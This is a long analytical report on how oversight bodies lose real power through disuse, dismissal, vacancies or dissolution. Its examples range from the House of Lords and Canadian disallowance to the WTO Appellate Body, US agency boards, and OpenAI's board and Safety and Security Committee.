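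The Lords can also stop a bill by using up the time available for it. By early 2026 peers had proposed more than 1,000 amendments to a bill to legalise assisted dying, which the Commons had passed the previous June. Supporters accused a small group of peers of trying to talk the bill out, and opponents said it needed close scrutiny. It was a private member's bill with no manifesto promise behind it, so the Salisbury convention offered little guidance. Such a bill fails if it has not passed when the parliamentary session ends, even if no peer votes against it.

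### The Canadian Senate

Canada's Senate has more formal power than the Lords. Its members are also appointed, but they can reject almost any bill, and the House of Commons has no equivalent of the Parliament Acts. The main exception is a constitutional amendment, which the Senate can delay for only 180 days.

In 1988 the Liberal majority in the Canadian Senate delayed a bill to implement a free-trade agreement with the United States until voters could decide the issue in an election. The Conservative government won, and the Senate passed the bill. In 1991 a tied Senate vote defeated a bill to restrict abortion. In 2010 Conservative senators voted down a climate bill that opposition parties had passed in the House of Commons over the objections of the Conservative minority government.

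In 1988, senators asked for an election and accepted its result, much as the Lords did with the 1909 budget. The 2010 vote is harder to reconcile with the idea that an unelected chamber uses its veto only to consult the people. Senators acted against the majority of the elected house, but the government did not want to punish them.

### The atrophy argument

The law professor Adrian Vermeule gave a general account of how powers die in *The Atrophy of Constitutional Powers*, published in the Oxford Journal of Legal Studies (2012). The argument has four steps:

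1. A body goes for a long time without using a power.
2. Others come to rely on its restraint.
3. A new use therefore looks illegitimate, and others punish it.
4. The body foresees the punishment and abstains, which makes the period of disuse longer still.

Each time the holder of a power lets an occasion pass, the punishment for using it later grows, which makes the holder less likely to use it. Suppose that using a power is worth 5 to its holder on an ordinary occasion and 12 in a crisis, and that the punishment starts at 2 and rises by 1 with each missed occasion. After four missed occasions the punishment is 6, so the holder will no longer use the power in ordinary cases. After eleven it is 13, and the holder will not use it even in a crisis.

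The veto's holder may have let the first four occasions pass because it agreed with the proposals, rather than out of timidity. Its veto can still weaken if others read that agreement as a promise never to object.

The comparative lawyer Richard Albert sets a stricter test for desuetude, or loss through disuse, in *Constitutional Amendment by Constitutional Desuetude* (2014). In his account, a constitutional provision loses its binding force only when political actors knowingly leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it. A power would therefore survive if nobody had had reason to use it, or if its holder kept claiming it.

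Both accounts depend on conventions, the unwritten rules that officials treat as binding. Officials may follow such a rule because they fear punishment or because they sincerely feel a duty to, and as Vermeule notes in *Conventions in Court* (2013), an outsider can hardly tell which. A frightened official can easily claim to be acting on principle. The difference matters once the threat goes away, because an official who held back out of fear will start using the power again, while one who held back on principle probably won't.

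The punishments Vermeule lists are political: public blame, retaliation by opponents, refusal to cooperate and defeat at the polls. The Victorian lawyer A. V. Dicey thought that public opinion ultimately enforced conventions, according to Whittington (2013), in *The Status of Unwritten Constitutional Conventions in the United States*. Dicey also thought that conventions could change "almost from year to year". If he was right, a power that public opinion has made unusable may become usable again.

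### Two powers that look dead

Royal assent, which a British bill needs to become law, illustrates the fourth step of the atrophy argument. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse it. In 1708, on her ministers' advice, she blocked a bill to arm a Scottish militia. In 1913 and 1914, some Conservatives urged George V to refuse assent to a bill for Irish self-government. He seriously considered refusing but signed the bill because he feared that setting the crown against an elected government would damage the monarchy.

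The New York Review of Books reports that in 1999 the queen blocked a bill that would have transferred the power to authorise military strikes on Iraq from her to the Commons. She did this by refusing royal consent, not by vetoing the bill. Parliament needs this consent before it can finish debating a bill that affects the crown's own powers. The government opposed the bill, and by convention the monarch gives or withholds consent as ministers advise, so the crown's power to stop a bill has survived where elected ministers control it.

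Canada's constitution lets the federal government cancel a provincial law within a year, a power known as disallowance. ABlawg (2024), a law blog at the University of Calgary, counts 65 uses between 1867 and 1896, 31 from then until 1920, and 16 from then until 1943. These add up to 112, but the post gives a total of 121.

According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019), disallowance became rare after 1911 but revived briefly after Alberta elected a radical Social Credit government in 1935. The last law disallowed was a 1943 Alberta statute that banned the sale of land to "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a Protestant sect. A 1971 constitutional plan would have abolished the power, but it failed, and the major reform of 1982 left the power in the constitution.

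Canadian lawyers disagree about whether the power of disallowance still exists, according to an article from the Centre for Constitutional Studies. One scholar, Ross, argues that a convention against disallowance would bind only if everyone affected accepted it, and no prime minister has declared the power obsolete. In 1975 Pierre Trudeau said he would use it only in "rare cases", which implies he thought he could. Albert answers that the power is spent and that some political actors do treat it as obsolete.

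Ross has the stronger legal argument if Albert's own test requires public repudiation, because Trudeau's remark maintained the claim to the power. In practice, Albert seems right. A province drafting a controversial law today worries about the courts, not disallowance, so the power probably changes nothing. The courts' role also suggests a rival explanation for the long disuse. Ottawa can ask judges to strike down a provincial law, and judges can apply the rights charter that Canada adopted in 1982. The government may have stopped using disallowance because it found an easier substitute, not because it feared punishment.

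### Can disuse change the law?

Saikrishna Prakash, an American law professor who reads the US constitution by its original meaning, rejects the idea that practice can amend a constitution. Officials hold their powers on behalf of the public, he argues, and can't give them away any more than a senator can transfer a vote. They may choose not to use a power, but they can't bind their successors to that choice. Any number of presidents could decide to serve only one term, for example, without making it a rule for the next. He applies the same reasoning to duties. The Fourteenth Amendment requires Congress to reduce the representation of states that deny people the vote. Congress has ignored this duty for generations, but in his view it remains in force.

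He also doubts that long practice reflects wisdom. Politicians may leave a power unused because they want to avoid a difficult vote or because their own party holds the presidency. Presidents can also act faster than Congress or the courts, so a constitution that practice can amend will tend to change in their favour.

US Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related worry in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), a gun case. She warned that assuming early legislatures used all the power they had would amount to a "use it or lose it" rule. A post in Reason pairs this with the reverse rule, under which a government gains a power it never had by exercising it for long enough. Anyone who accepts one of these rules will find it hard to explain why the other is wrong.

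Prakash's objection defeats the strong version of the atrophy argument, in which disuse cancels the legal right. It does little against the weaker version, in which the right survives but nobody expects its holder to use it. Prakash describes real constitutional change as having no rules, and says that a single bold act can start it. A president who ignored a convention of restraint could therefore make an unused power usable again, even if lawyers had concluded that it had lapsed. *“Institutional Settlement” in a Provisional Constitutional Order* likewise treats unwritten arrangements as provisional.

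Courts are unlikely to settle whether a power has lapsed through disuse. In 1981 Canada's Supreme Court said that a convention required provincial consent to major constitutional changes, but that judges could only recognise the convention, not enforce it. Vermeule thinks most courts should take this approach. On that view, a court would not stop a Canadian government from using disallowance, its power to annul provincial laws, merely because the power had long gone unused, so voters and provinces would have to stop it.

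### Powers that came back

The Scotland Act 1998 created a Scottish Parliament and let a British minister block its bills, but only with reasonable grounds to believe that a bill would harm the operation of the law on a subject reserved to London. No minister used the power for more than two decades. In January 2023 the Scottish secretary, Alister Jack, blocked a bill to make it easier for people to change their legal gender. The Scottish Parliament had passed it by 86 votes to 39. The Scottish government called the block an attack on devolution and sued. It lost in December 2023 and did not appeal.

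Disallowance is a similar power, and by the atrophy argument Jack's order should have been politically damaging. But ministers had repeatedly said that the power was available as a last resort, a judge could check the order against the legal test in the Act, and polls suggested that many Scots disliked the bill. The power had also gone unused for only a short time by constitutional standards, and few earlier Scottish bills had given the UK government a reason to use it.

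The Congressional Review Act, a US law of 1996, lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule by passing a resolution. The Senate minority can't filibuster the resolution, but the president can veto it. The act is therefore lawful, unlike the similar legislative veto that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983. Congress and the president cancelled one rule in 2001, on injuries from repetitive work, and no others until 2017, when they cancelled 15. They cancelled 22 in 2025.

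Presidents rarely sign a resolution against their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act works mainly when a new president's party also controls both houses and can cancel the last president's late rules. Between 2001 and 2025 these conditions arose five times, in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Congress used the Act each time except in 2009, when Democrats were in control. The years without use are therefore weak evidence that the power was dormant, since Congress usually used it when it had the chance.

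Congress also expanded the power after reviving it. In 2025 it used the power to cancel permissions for California to set its own vehicle-emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had advised that the permissions were not rules covered by the Act.

Canada's "notwithstanding clause" is harder to reconcile with the atrophy argument, because governments turned to it again after some lawyers had concluded it was no longer usable. It lets a legislature keep a law in force for five years at a time even if the law breaches certain rights in the 1982 charter. Outside Quebec, governments barely used it for decades. Then Quebec invoked it in 2019 for a ban on religious symbols among some public employees, Ontario in 2021 for limits on election advertising, Saskatchewan in 2023 for a policy on pupils' pronouns, and Alberta in 2025 to end a teachers'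 strike.

Ontario's experience shows that a government can face a serious backlash for using the notwithstanding clause. In November 2022, the province used the clause to impose a contract on school support staff and ban them from striking. Unions threatened a much wider strike, and within days the government promised to repeal the law. Its use of the clause the year before had provoked no comparable backlash.

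### What separates them

One explanation is that elected holders can revive a power and unelected ones can't:

| Power | Silence before use | Holder | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lords' rejection of a budget | Over 200 years | Unelected | Parliament removed the power |
| Commons' right to pass a bill alone | 1949–1991 | Elected | Three further uses by 2004 |
| British order blocking a Scottish bill | 1999–2023 | Elected | A court upheld it |
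| Congressional Review Act | 2001–2017 | Elected | Frequent use |
| Royal veto | Since 1708 | Unelected | Still unused |
| Disallowance | Since 1943 | Elected | Still unused |

Voters can also revive a power directly. By convention, American presidents served no more than two terms until Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third in 1940 and won. His opponents could call this a breach, but the voters who could have punished him for it had just re-elected him. The country later had to amend the constitution to restore the limit.

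Disallowance does not fit this pattern, because elected ministers hold the power. They would, however, be using it against an elected provincial legislature, which can claim its own mandate. The Scottish Parliament can claim one too, so a rival mandate does not explain why the power to block Scottish bills revived and disallowance did not. The legal test for blocking a Scottish bill may have mattered more. It allowed the minister to give a legal reason that a court could review, whereas a Canadian cabinet can cancel a provincial law simply because it dislikes it.

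Who could punish the House of Lords, and how badly they wanted to, explains the outcomes of its disputes with the government in 1909 and 2015 better than how its members got their seats. In 1909 the government wanted to break the chamber's power and had the Commons votes to do it. In 2015 the Lords succeeded in opposing cuts to tax credits, even though its members had no mandate. The cuts were unpopular, several Conservative MPs wanted them softened, and the government dropped its plan to punish the chamber.

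Opinion about what is legitimate can also shift without an election. Prakash and Sunstein (2025) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* that radical constitutional change sometimes comes from public pressure and sometimes from legal elites, who promote a new constitutional order and then impose it. A government that wanted to use disallowance again might therefore begin with articles and legal opinions, well before it cancelled a law. The provinces would have reason to take these seriously, even though the power has not been used for more than 80 years.

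## Override, dismissal and empty seats

Disuse weakens an oversight body's powers slowly, without anyone having to intend it. The body can also lose its real power within days if someone overrides its decision, dismisses its members, leaves its seats empty or closes it. The law that set out its mandate often stays the same, so its formal powers appear unchanged.

### Who controls each route

| Route | Who controls it | Speed in one case |
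|---|---|---|
| Override | Whoever the law names, often a legislature | One month for a British spending bill |
| Dismissal | Whoever can remove members | Two days' notice at a US privacy board |
| Vacancy | Whoever nominates or confirms members | About two and a half years at the world trade court |
| Dissolution | Whoever created the body | At once, for a US cyber board |

An override usually damages an oversight body less than dismissing its members or leaving seats empty. It publicly sets aside one decision, and whoever overrides the body has to repeat the procedure next time, as the House of Commons must under the Parliament Act 1911.

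Leaving seats empty is slower than dismissal but harder to challenge, because nobody has made a decision that a court could review. Closing a body altogether normally takes a new statute if a statute created it, but a minister or company can close an advisory panel with a memo, as some AI companies have done.

### How success weakens a board

A board can lose its independence without any open conflict. Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, asked how directors can monitor a chief executive who helps to choose them. Their model has five steps:

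1. The company does well or badly, and the board revises its opinion of the chief executive's ability.
2. The board either replaces him or bargains with him over his pay and the board's membership.
3. The board decides whether to pay for a closer look at the ability of whoever is now in charge. More independent directors are more likely to do so.
4. If the closer look goes badly, the board can dismiss him.
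5. The company earns its final profits, which depend on the ability of the person then in charge.

The chief executive wants a less independent board, because a closer look can only increase his risk of dismissal. If he has done well, he is hard to replace and can ask for concessions. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) explains why directors give up some independence rather than paying him more. Every board thinks its level of independence is about right, so giving up a little does very little harm, whereas an extra dollar of pay costs the company a full dollar.

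Suppose that the board loses d² by giving up d units of independence, that the chief executive values each unit as much as one unit of pay, and that he can insist on gains worth 1. If the board meets the demand entirely in pay, it loses 1. The board loses least by giving up half a unit of independence, a loss of 0.25, and adding 0.5 in pay, for a total loss of 0.75.

The model ends after one such bargain. But if the new, less independent board also thinks its own level of independence is about right, the next concession will again seem minor. A series of good years could then weaken monitoring gradually, without any single step looking alarming.

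The evidence is mixed but mostly supports the model. Adams and colleagues cite a study by Boone and others in which chief executives with longer tenure or more shares had less independent boards. Baker and Gompers found no significant link between tenure and board independence, but their other measures of bargaining power fitted the model.

Weaker monitoring isn't always a mistake. In the model, the chief executive earns it by performing well, which gives the board less reason to worry about him. Adams and colleagues also describe models in which a board that can easily fire its chief executive uses the threat to push down his pay, so he puts less effort into the company. These arguments for weaker monitoring are less convincing when the board's job is to prevent harm to outsiders, because high profits are some evidence that a manager is good at business but little evidence of whether his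 factories are safe.

### Why directors keep their doubts to themselves

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, considers directors who could lose their seats for speaking up:

1. Each director privately learns something about the manager's ability.
2. Each decides whether to criticise him, without knowing what the others have learned.
3. If enough directors criticise him, the board dismisses him.
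4. If too few do, he stays, and the critics may lose their seats.

A simplified version has two directors, who must both speak up to remove the manager. Each gains 1 if he is removed, but a director who speaks up alone loses her seat, which she values at 4. If p is the chance that the other director will speak up, a director's expected gain from speaking up is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 0.8.

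A director with moderate doubts might put p at 0.6 and say nothing, and a colleague with the same doubts may do the same. If the company has just failed to pay its staff, each may put p at 0.95, and both will speak. The board therefore acts only when the evidence is overwhelming. If the seat were worth 1 instead of 4, p would only have to exceed 0.5, so well-paid or prestigious seats can make a board more timid.

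Directors may not act even on overwhelming evidence if each expects the others to stay silent. Talking privately first can solve this problem, as it did for the directors of one of the Israeli companies described earlier. Critics who win the vote may still lose their seats, as most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman from OpenAI in 2023 did when he returned days later.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that handles workplace discrimination, is a hard case for Warther's model. President Trump fired two of its Democratic members in January 2025, and the White House cited their public statements. *A lone voice of dissent against Trump's agenda remains* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the remaining Democrat, Kalpana Kotagal, has dissented for nearly two years, knowing that Trump could fire her too. She asked what the point of staying would be if she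 didn't speak up.

Kotagal evidently values something besides keeping her seat, which the simple version doesn't account for. She may also be less likely to be fired than she looks, because the commission needs three members for major rules and lawsuits. She is the third, so firing her would obstruct the Republican majority's plans. The White House has not explained why it kept her.

### The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body

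When one government accuses another of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a panel hears the case and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body. It has seven seats, and three of its members must hear each appeal. WTO members fill the seats by consensus, so any government can block an appointment by objecting.

In 2016 the Obama administration blocked a second term for a South Korean member of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked all new appointments as the remaining members' terms ran out. Two of the last three members finished their terms on 10 December 2019, after which the body could not hear new appeals. The last member's term ended on 30 November 2020, and all seven seats have been empty since.

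The WTO's default rule has made the empty seats on its Appellate Body much more damaging. The WTO adopts a panel's ruling unless all its members agree not to or one side appeals. An appeal suspends the ruling until the Appellate Body decides, which it can't do while its seats are empty, so any losing government can in effect veto a ruling by appealing. Indonesia appealed in December 2022 after losing to the European Union over its ban on nickel ore exports, and the United States did the same a month later after losing cases on its steel and aluminium tariffs.

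The American complaints had some substance. The Appellate Body often missed its 90-day deadline, treated its earlier rulings almost as binding precedent, and let members finish cases after their terms had ended. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted rules on these points with other governments' support. The United States rejected them, arguing that new wording was useless if the Appellate Body ignored the existing rules. The EU and others set up a substitute appeals system in 2020, but it binds only the governments that join, and the United States hasn't joined.

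### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. It can't stop a programme, but its members can read classified files and publish what they find. It has five seats and a quorum of three.

In January 2025 the board had three Democratic members and one Republican, Beth Williams. The White House pressed the Democrats to resign. On 21 January two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails giving them two days to do so, and they received termination notices when they did not (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). Williams became the board's only remaining member.

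The third Democrat's term was due to end that week anyway, WLS-AM reported, while Felten's ran to January 2026 and LeBlanc's to January 2029. If Trump had waited for their terms to end, the board would probably have kept its quorum for another year. Dismissing them was faster but led to a lawsuit that waiting would have avoided.

Vacancies had disabled the board before, without any dismissals. In his first term, President Obama nominated too few people to make a quorum, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board." The board lost its quorum again in 2017. *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (The Intercept, 2017) describes emails that show members hurrying to finish classified reports before two of them left.

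In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton, who had earlier presided over the surveillance court, ruled the dismissals unlawful and ordered LeBlanc and Felten reinstated. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended his order on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). In November 2026, about 22 months after the dismissals, the case was back before that court, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026).

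The board still does some work. In April 2026, weeks before a law allowing warrantless collection of foreigners' communications was due to expire, its staff published a report that largely praised the law. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) says the report warned that FBI agents might not be searching the collected data for information about Americans often enough. These searches fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose by about a third in 2025.

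Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of one member. The board replied that staff had followed rules adopted by a quorum in October 2024. Both may be right, but the rules let a board with one member publish under the same name as a board with five. Readers may not notice the difference, so a nearly empty board can help the agencies it oversees more than a closed one could.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

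In 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts who would investigate major hacks. The board had no power to compel evidence. In April 2024 it found that Microsoft's poor security culture had helped Chinese hackers get into US officials' email. Later that year it began investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American phone companies.

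On 20 January 2025 the acting homeland security secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees, including this board, and the inquiry stopped. In his memo he wrote of eliminating "the misuse of resources" and invited members to reapply. Biden's order stayed in force, so Huffman had dismissed the members rather than abolished the board, though the practical result was the same. In June 2025 Democratic senators were still asking the department to re-establish it.

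There were good reasons to reform the board, but none of them required stopping the Salt Typhoon inquiry before it had reported. Biden had told the board to start with SolarWinds, a major Russian hack of government networks, but it never reviewed that case. Its members also had other jobs, and some worked for competitors of the companies they investigated.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the two remaining Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this limit was unconstitutional, and overruled a 1935 precedent. The president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar agencies without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's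 *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

The same day, the justices ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continued. Trump had claimed a cause for firing her but had not given her a proper chance to answer it (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

The majority based its case for removal on accountability. Voters can dismiss a president but not a commissioner, and the president has to answer for a commissioner only if he can remove her. The majority added that "independent" agencies often end up obeying Congress instead. Weingast and Moran found that the FTC's cases followed the politics of a Senate subcommittee, which gives that claim some support.

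Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, objected that the ruling upset more than a century of practice. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who was in the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies such broad powers if it had known that presidents could fire their members at will.

The accountability argument is strong for an agency that makes binding rules and prosecutes companies, but much weaker for a body that only reports on the executive. Firing members of the privacy board doesn't make a president more answerable to voters, because it leaves voters with less information to judge him by. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect members of bodies with no executive power. But the privacy board's statute doesn't expressly limit removal, so LeBlanc and Felten have to argue that Congress implied a limit when it moved the board out of the president's office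 and deleted a clause that had members serving at his pleasure.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require a quorum or a supermajority. Under a quorum rule, the Senate could stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm new members, and after *Slaughter*, a president could do so by firing existing ones. A rule meant to prevent one party from running an agency alone can therefore make the agency easier to shut down.

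### Correction or disablement

Some bodies deserve to close. The US Civil Aeronautics Board set airlines' fares and routes. In 1978 Congress decided that competition would do this better and passed a law phasing out the board's powers over several years. The board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn, had campaigned for deregulation. The board closed at the end of 1984, and the Department of Transportation took over its remaining duties.

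An observer can look first at what happened to the body's work. Congress openly decided that the government should stop setting air fares. Nobody openly decided to end appeals at the WTO, whose members still have a treaty right to them. Fifteen months after the dismissals at the privacy board, one member was still doing work designed for five. Long vacancies suggest that the objection is to the oversight itself, because someone who objects to particular members usually wants to replace them. They aren't proof, since the Senate can also be slow to confirm people.

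The stated reason also matters, especially if someone independent can check it. "Neglect of duty" is a claim about conduct that a court can test, but "inconsistent with priorities" could apply to any member who disagrees. The American complaints about the WTO were specific enough to test, which counts in their favour. Rejecting Walker's draft weakened the United States' case, though less than if it had given no reason.

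Huffman dismissed the cyber board during an inquiry, but his memo covered every advisory committee in the department, so the timing gives little evidence that he wanted to stop that inquiry in particular. The department's next actions are more informative, because it could have reappointed the investigators or given their work to someone else.

The EEOC may soon provide a clearer test. Trump has nominated a third Republican, Matt Zandi, whose confirmation would give Republicans a quorum without Kotagal. At Zandi's Senate hearing on 2 December 2026, Democrats predicted that Trump would fire her once Zandi was confirmed. They wanted Trump to nominate a Democrat for the fifth seat first. Earlier presidents of both parties had accepted such pairings, as Trump did in his first term. The committee's Republican chairman, Bill Cassidy, has also urged the White House to nominate a Democrat but would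 not delay Zandi's nomination to get one.

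## OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee

The overseers in the last section lost their seats because someone with power over them wanted them gone. Nobody had that power over the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, but most of the directors who used the board's strongest power in 2023 left within days.

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still controlled the business that built and sold its AI models. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to that business but had no vote on the board.

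### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. No shareholder or official had a legal right to override them.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have refused to give in, but they might have been left with almost no staff.

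Within five days of removing Altman, the board agreed to bring him back. Three of the four directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed, and two new directors joined him.

OpenAI's board may still be able to use its power to dismiss the chief executive, despite this reversal. The directors had given staff and investors almost no reasons for the dismissal. A board with a documented case and a successor ready might have kept enough people to stand by its decision. The directors also won some concessions, since Altman stayed off the board at first and accepted an outside inquiry. But every later director knows that three of the four who dismissed him lost their seats, so using the power probably now seems riskier.

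In March 2024 OpenAI said the inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the board acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. He then rejoined the board. OpenAI's summary attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about the safety of its products. The two are hard to separate completely, because some of the mistrust concerned what Altman had told directors about safety reviews.

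### The Deployment Safety Board

Some of those reviews were the responsibility of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was supposed to examine powerful new models before either company released them.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without waiting for the joint board's review. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described this to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first disputed his account, then confirmed it.

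The journalist Keach Hagey describes two other disputes in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Later, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers thought a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the joint board's review. Murati checked with the top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who was confused about where Altman had got that impression.

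The Indian test is the best established of these cases, because Microsoft had no reason to confirm it falsely. The other two could have been honest mistakes. But in all three, people at the companies decided, or said they could decide, what the joint board needed to see. The joint board did not refuse approval in any of them, so they don't show whether it could have stopped a release. Toner later said that inaccurate information about safety procedures had made it almost impossible for OpenAI's directors to know how well those procedures worked.

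### The committee's powers

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the company dissolved a team working on the control of very advanced AI. Altman was one of the committee's first members. He left that September, when it became what OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) called an independent oversight committee of the board.

The committee's new chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns.

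A year later OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) includes these terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
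- The committee belongs to the non-profit, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but may attend all its meetings and must receive the same safety information as its members.

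It remains unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's agreement to release a model or can go ahead unless the committee objects. An approval right suggests that OpenAI can't release a model until the committee agrees. But in an interview with O'Brien (2025) for *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, Kolter described the power more modestly as an ability to "request delays of model releases", which sounds closer to a veto. The contract would settle this, but OpenAI has not published it, though it had to give California a copy.

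The non-profit's board may also be able to narrow the committee's authority, because that authority comes from a resolution the board passed in September 2024. The agreement requires the non-profit to notify the attorney general before any material change, but doesn't require his consent.

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but that right is not exclusive, according to Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition of advocates who criticised the restructuring. A director who sits on both boards could therefore lose the company seat without the Foundation's agreement.

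### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said at the time that OpenAI's commitments could matter a lot or be "just … words on paper".

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had met no pushback. On many other occasions, he said, it had delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the transcript.

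This evidence is much stronger than anything supporters of challenge inspections can offer, because the committee has used its power and OpenAI's managers have reason to believe it could do so again. The frequent requests for information also fit the earlier prediction about a body that takes its work seriously but wants to avoid conflict.

The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Managers may have accepted the committee's judgement even when it disrupted their plans, or the committee may have asked only for delays that barely affected them. Outsiders would learn much less from a week's delay to a minor model than from a two-month delay to a flagship product during a race with competitors. Kolter was under oath, but he was describing his own committee in a case where OpenAI benefited from showing that the non-profit's oversight was real. His testimony would be far more informative with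 the names of the two models and the length of the delays.

### GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model with what it calls critical cyber capabilities, the highest level on its own scale. The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article relaying a TechCrunch report. This implies that the committee cleared Astra, but the article reports no vote or conditions.

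The committee had few written standards for judging the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, contained no safeguards for critical models because the company planned to add them before building one. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI classified Astra as critical without adding those safeguards to the framework, and that it was improvising others, such as isolated testing and stronger encryption.

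OpenAI could reply that it had paused some of Astra's training and testing in August while it strengthened security, and had promised to update the framework. Safeguards designed for a particular model may also be better than ones written a year earlier. But a standard set in advance is harder for managers to weaken when a launch is close, and the committee can cite it to refuse a launch without relying on its members' own confidence.

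### A second independent director

On 9 September, days after the release began, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

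In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

The California agreement also required "at least one current NFP [non-profit] director", besides the committee's chair, to serve only on the non-profit's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment gives the Foundation two such directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

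The word "current" is open to interpretation. OpenAI's *Our structure* had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that an existing director would give up a seat on the company's board. Adding a new director met the required number, but all nine directors who sat on both boards stayed on both. Two of those nine, the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined only in July, according to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement at the time.

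If all the committee's earlier members have stayed, it now has five members, three of whom also sit on the company's board. Those three could outvote Kolter and Christiano if the committee decides by simple majority.

### Overlapping boards and missing staff

OpenAI defends the overlap by saying it avoids fragmented governance and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. It can also point to the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions, whichever board they are serving on. If directors follow this rule, the overlap should do little harm.

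But the rule applies only to decisions that count as safety or security, and OpenAI hasn't explained publicly how it draws that line, so a director who sees a launch date as a commercial matter is free to weigh profits. Not For Private Gain also counts six of the ten directors who served before Christiano as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for instance, runs Quora, whose chatbot service Poe is a major OpenAI customer. Such ties give directors a reason to avoid annoying the company, though they don't show that anyone has voted badly.

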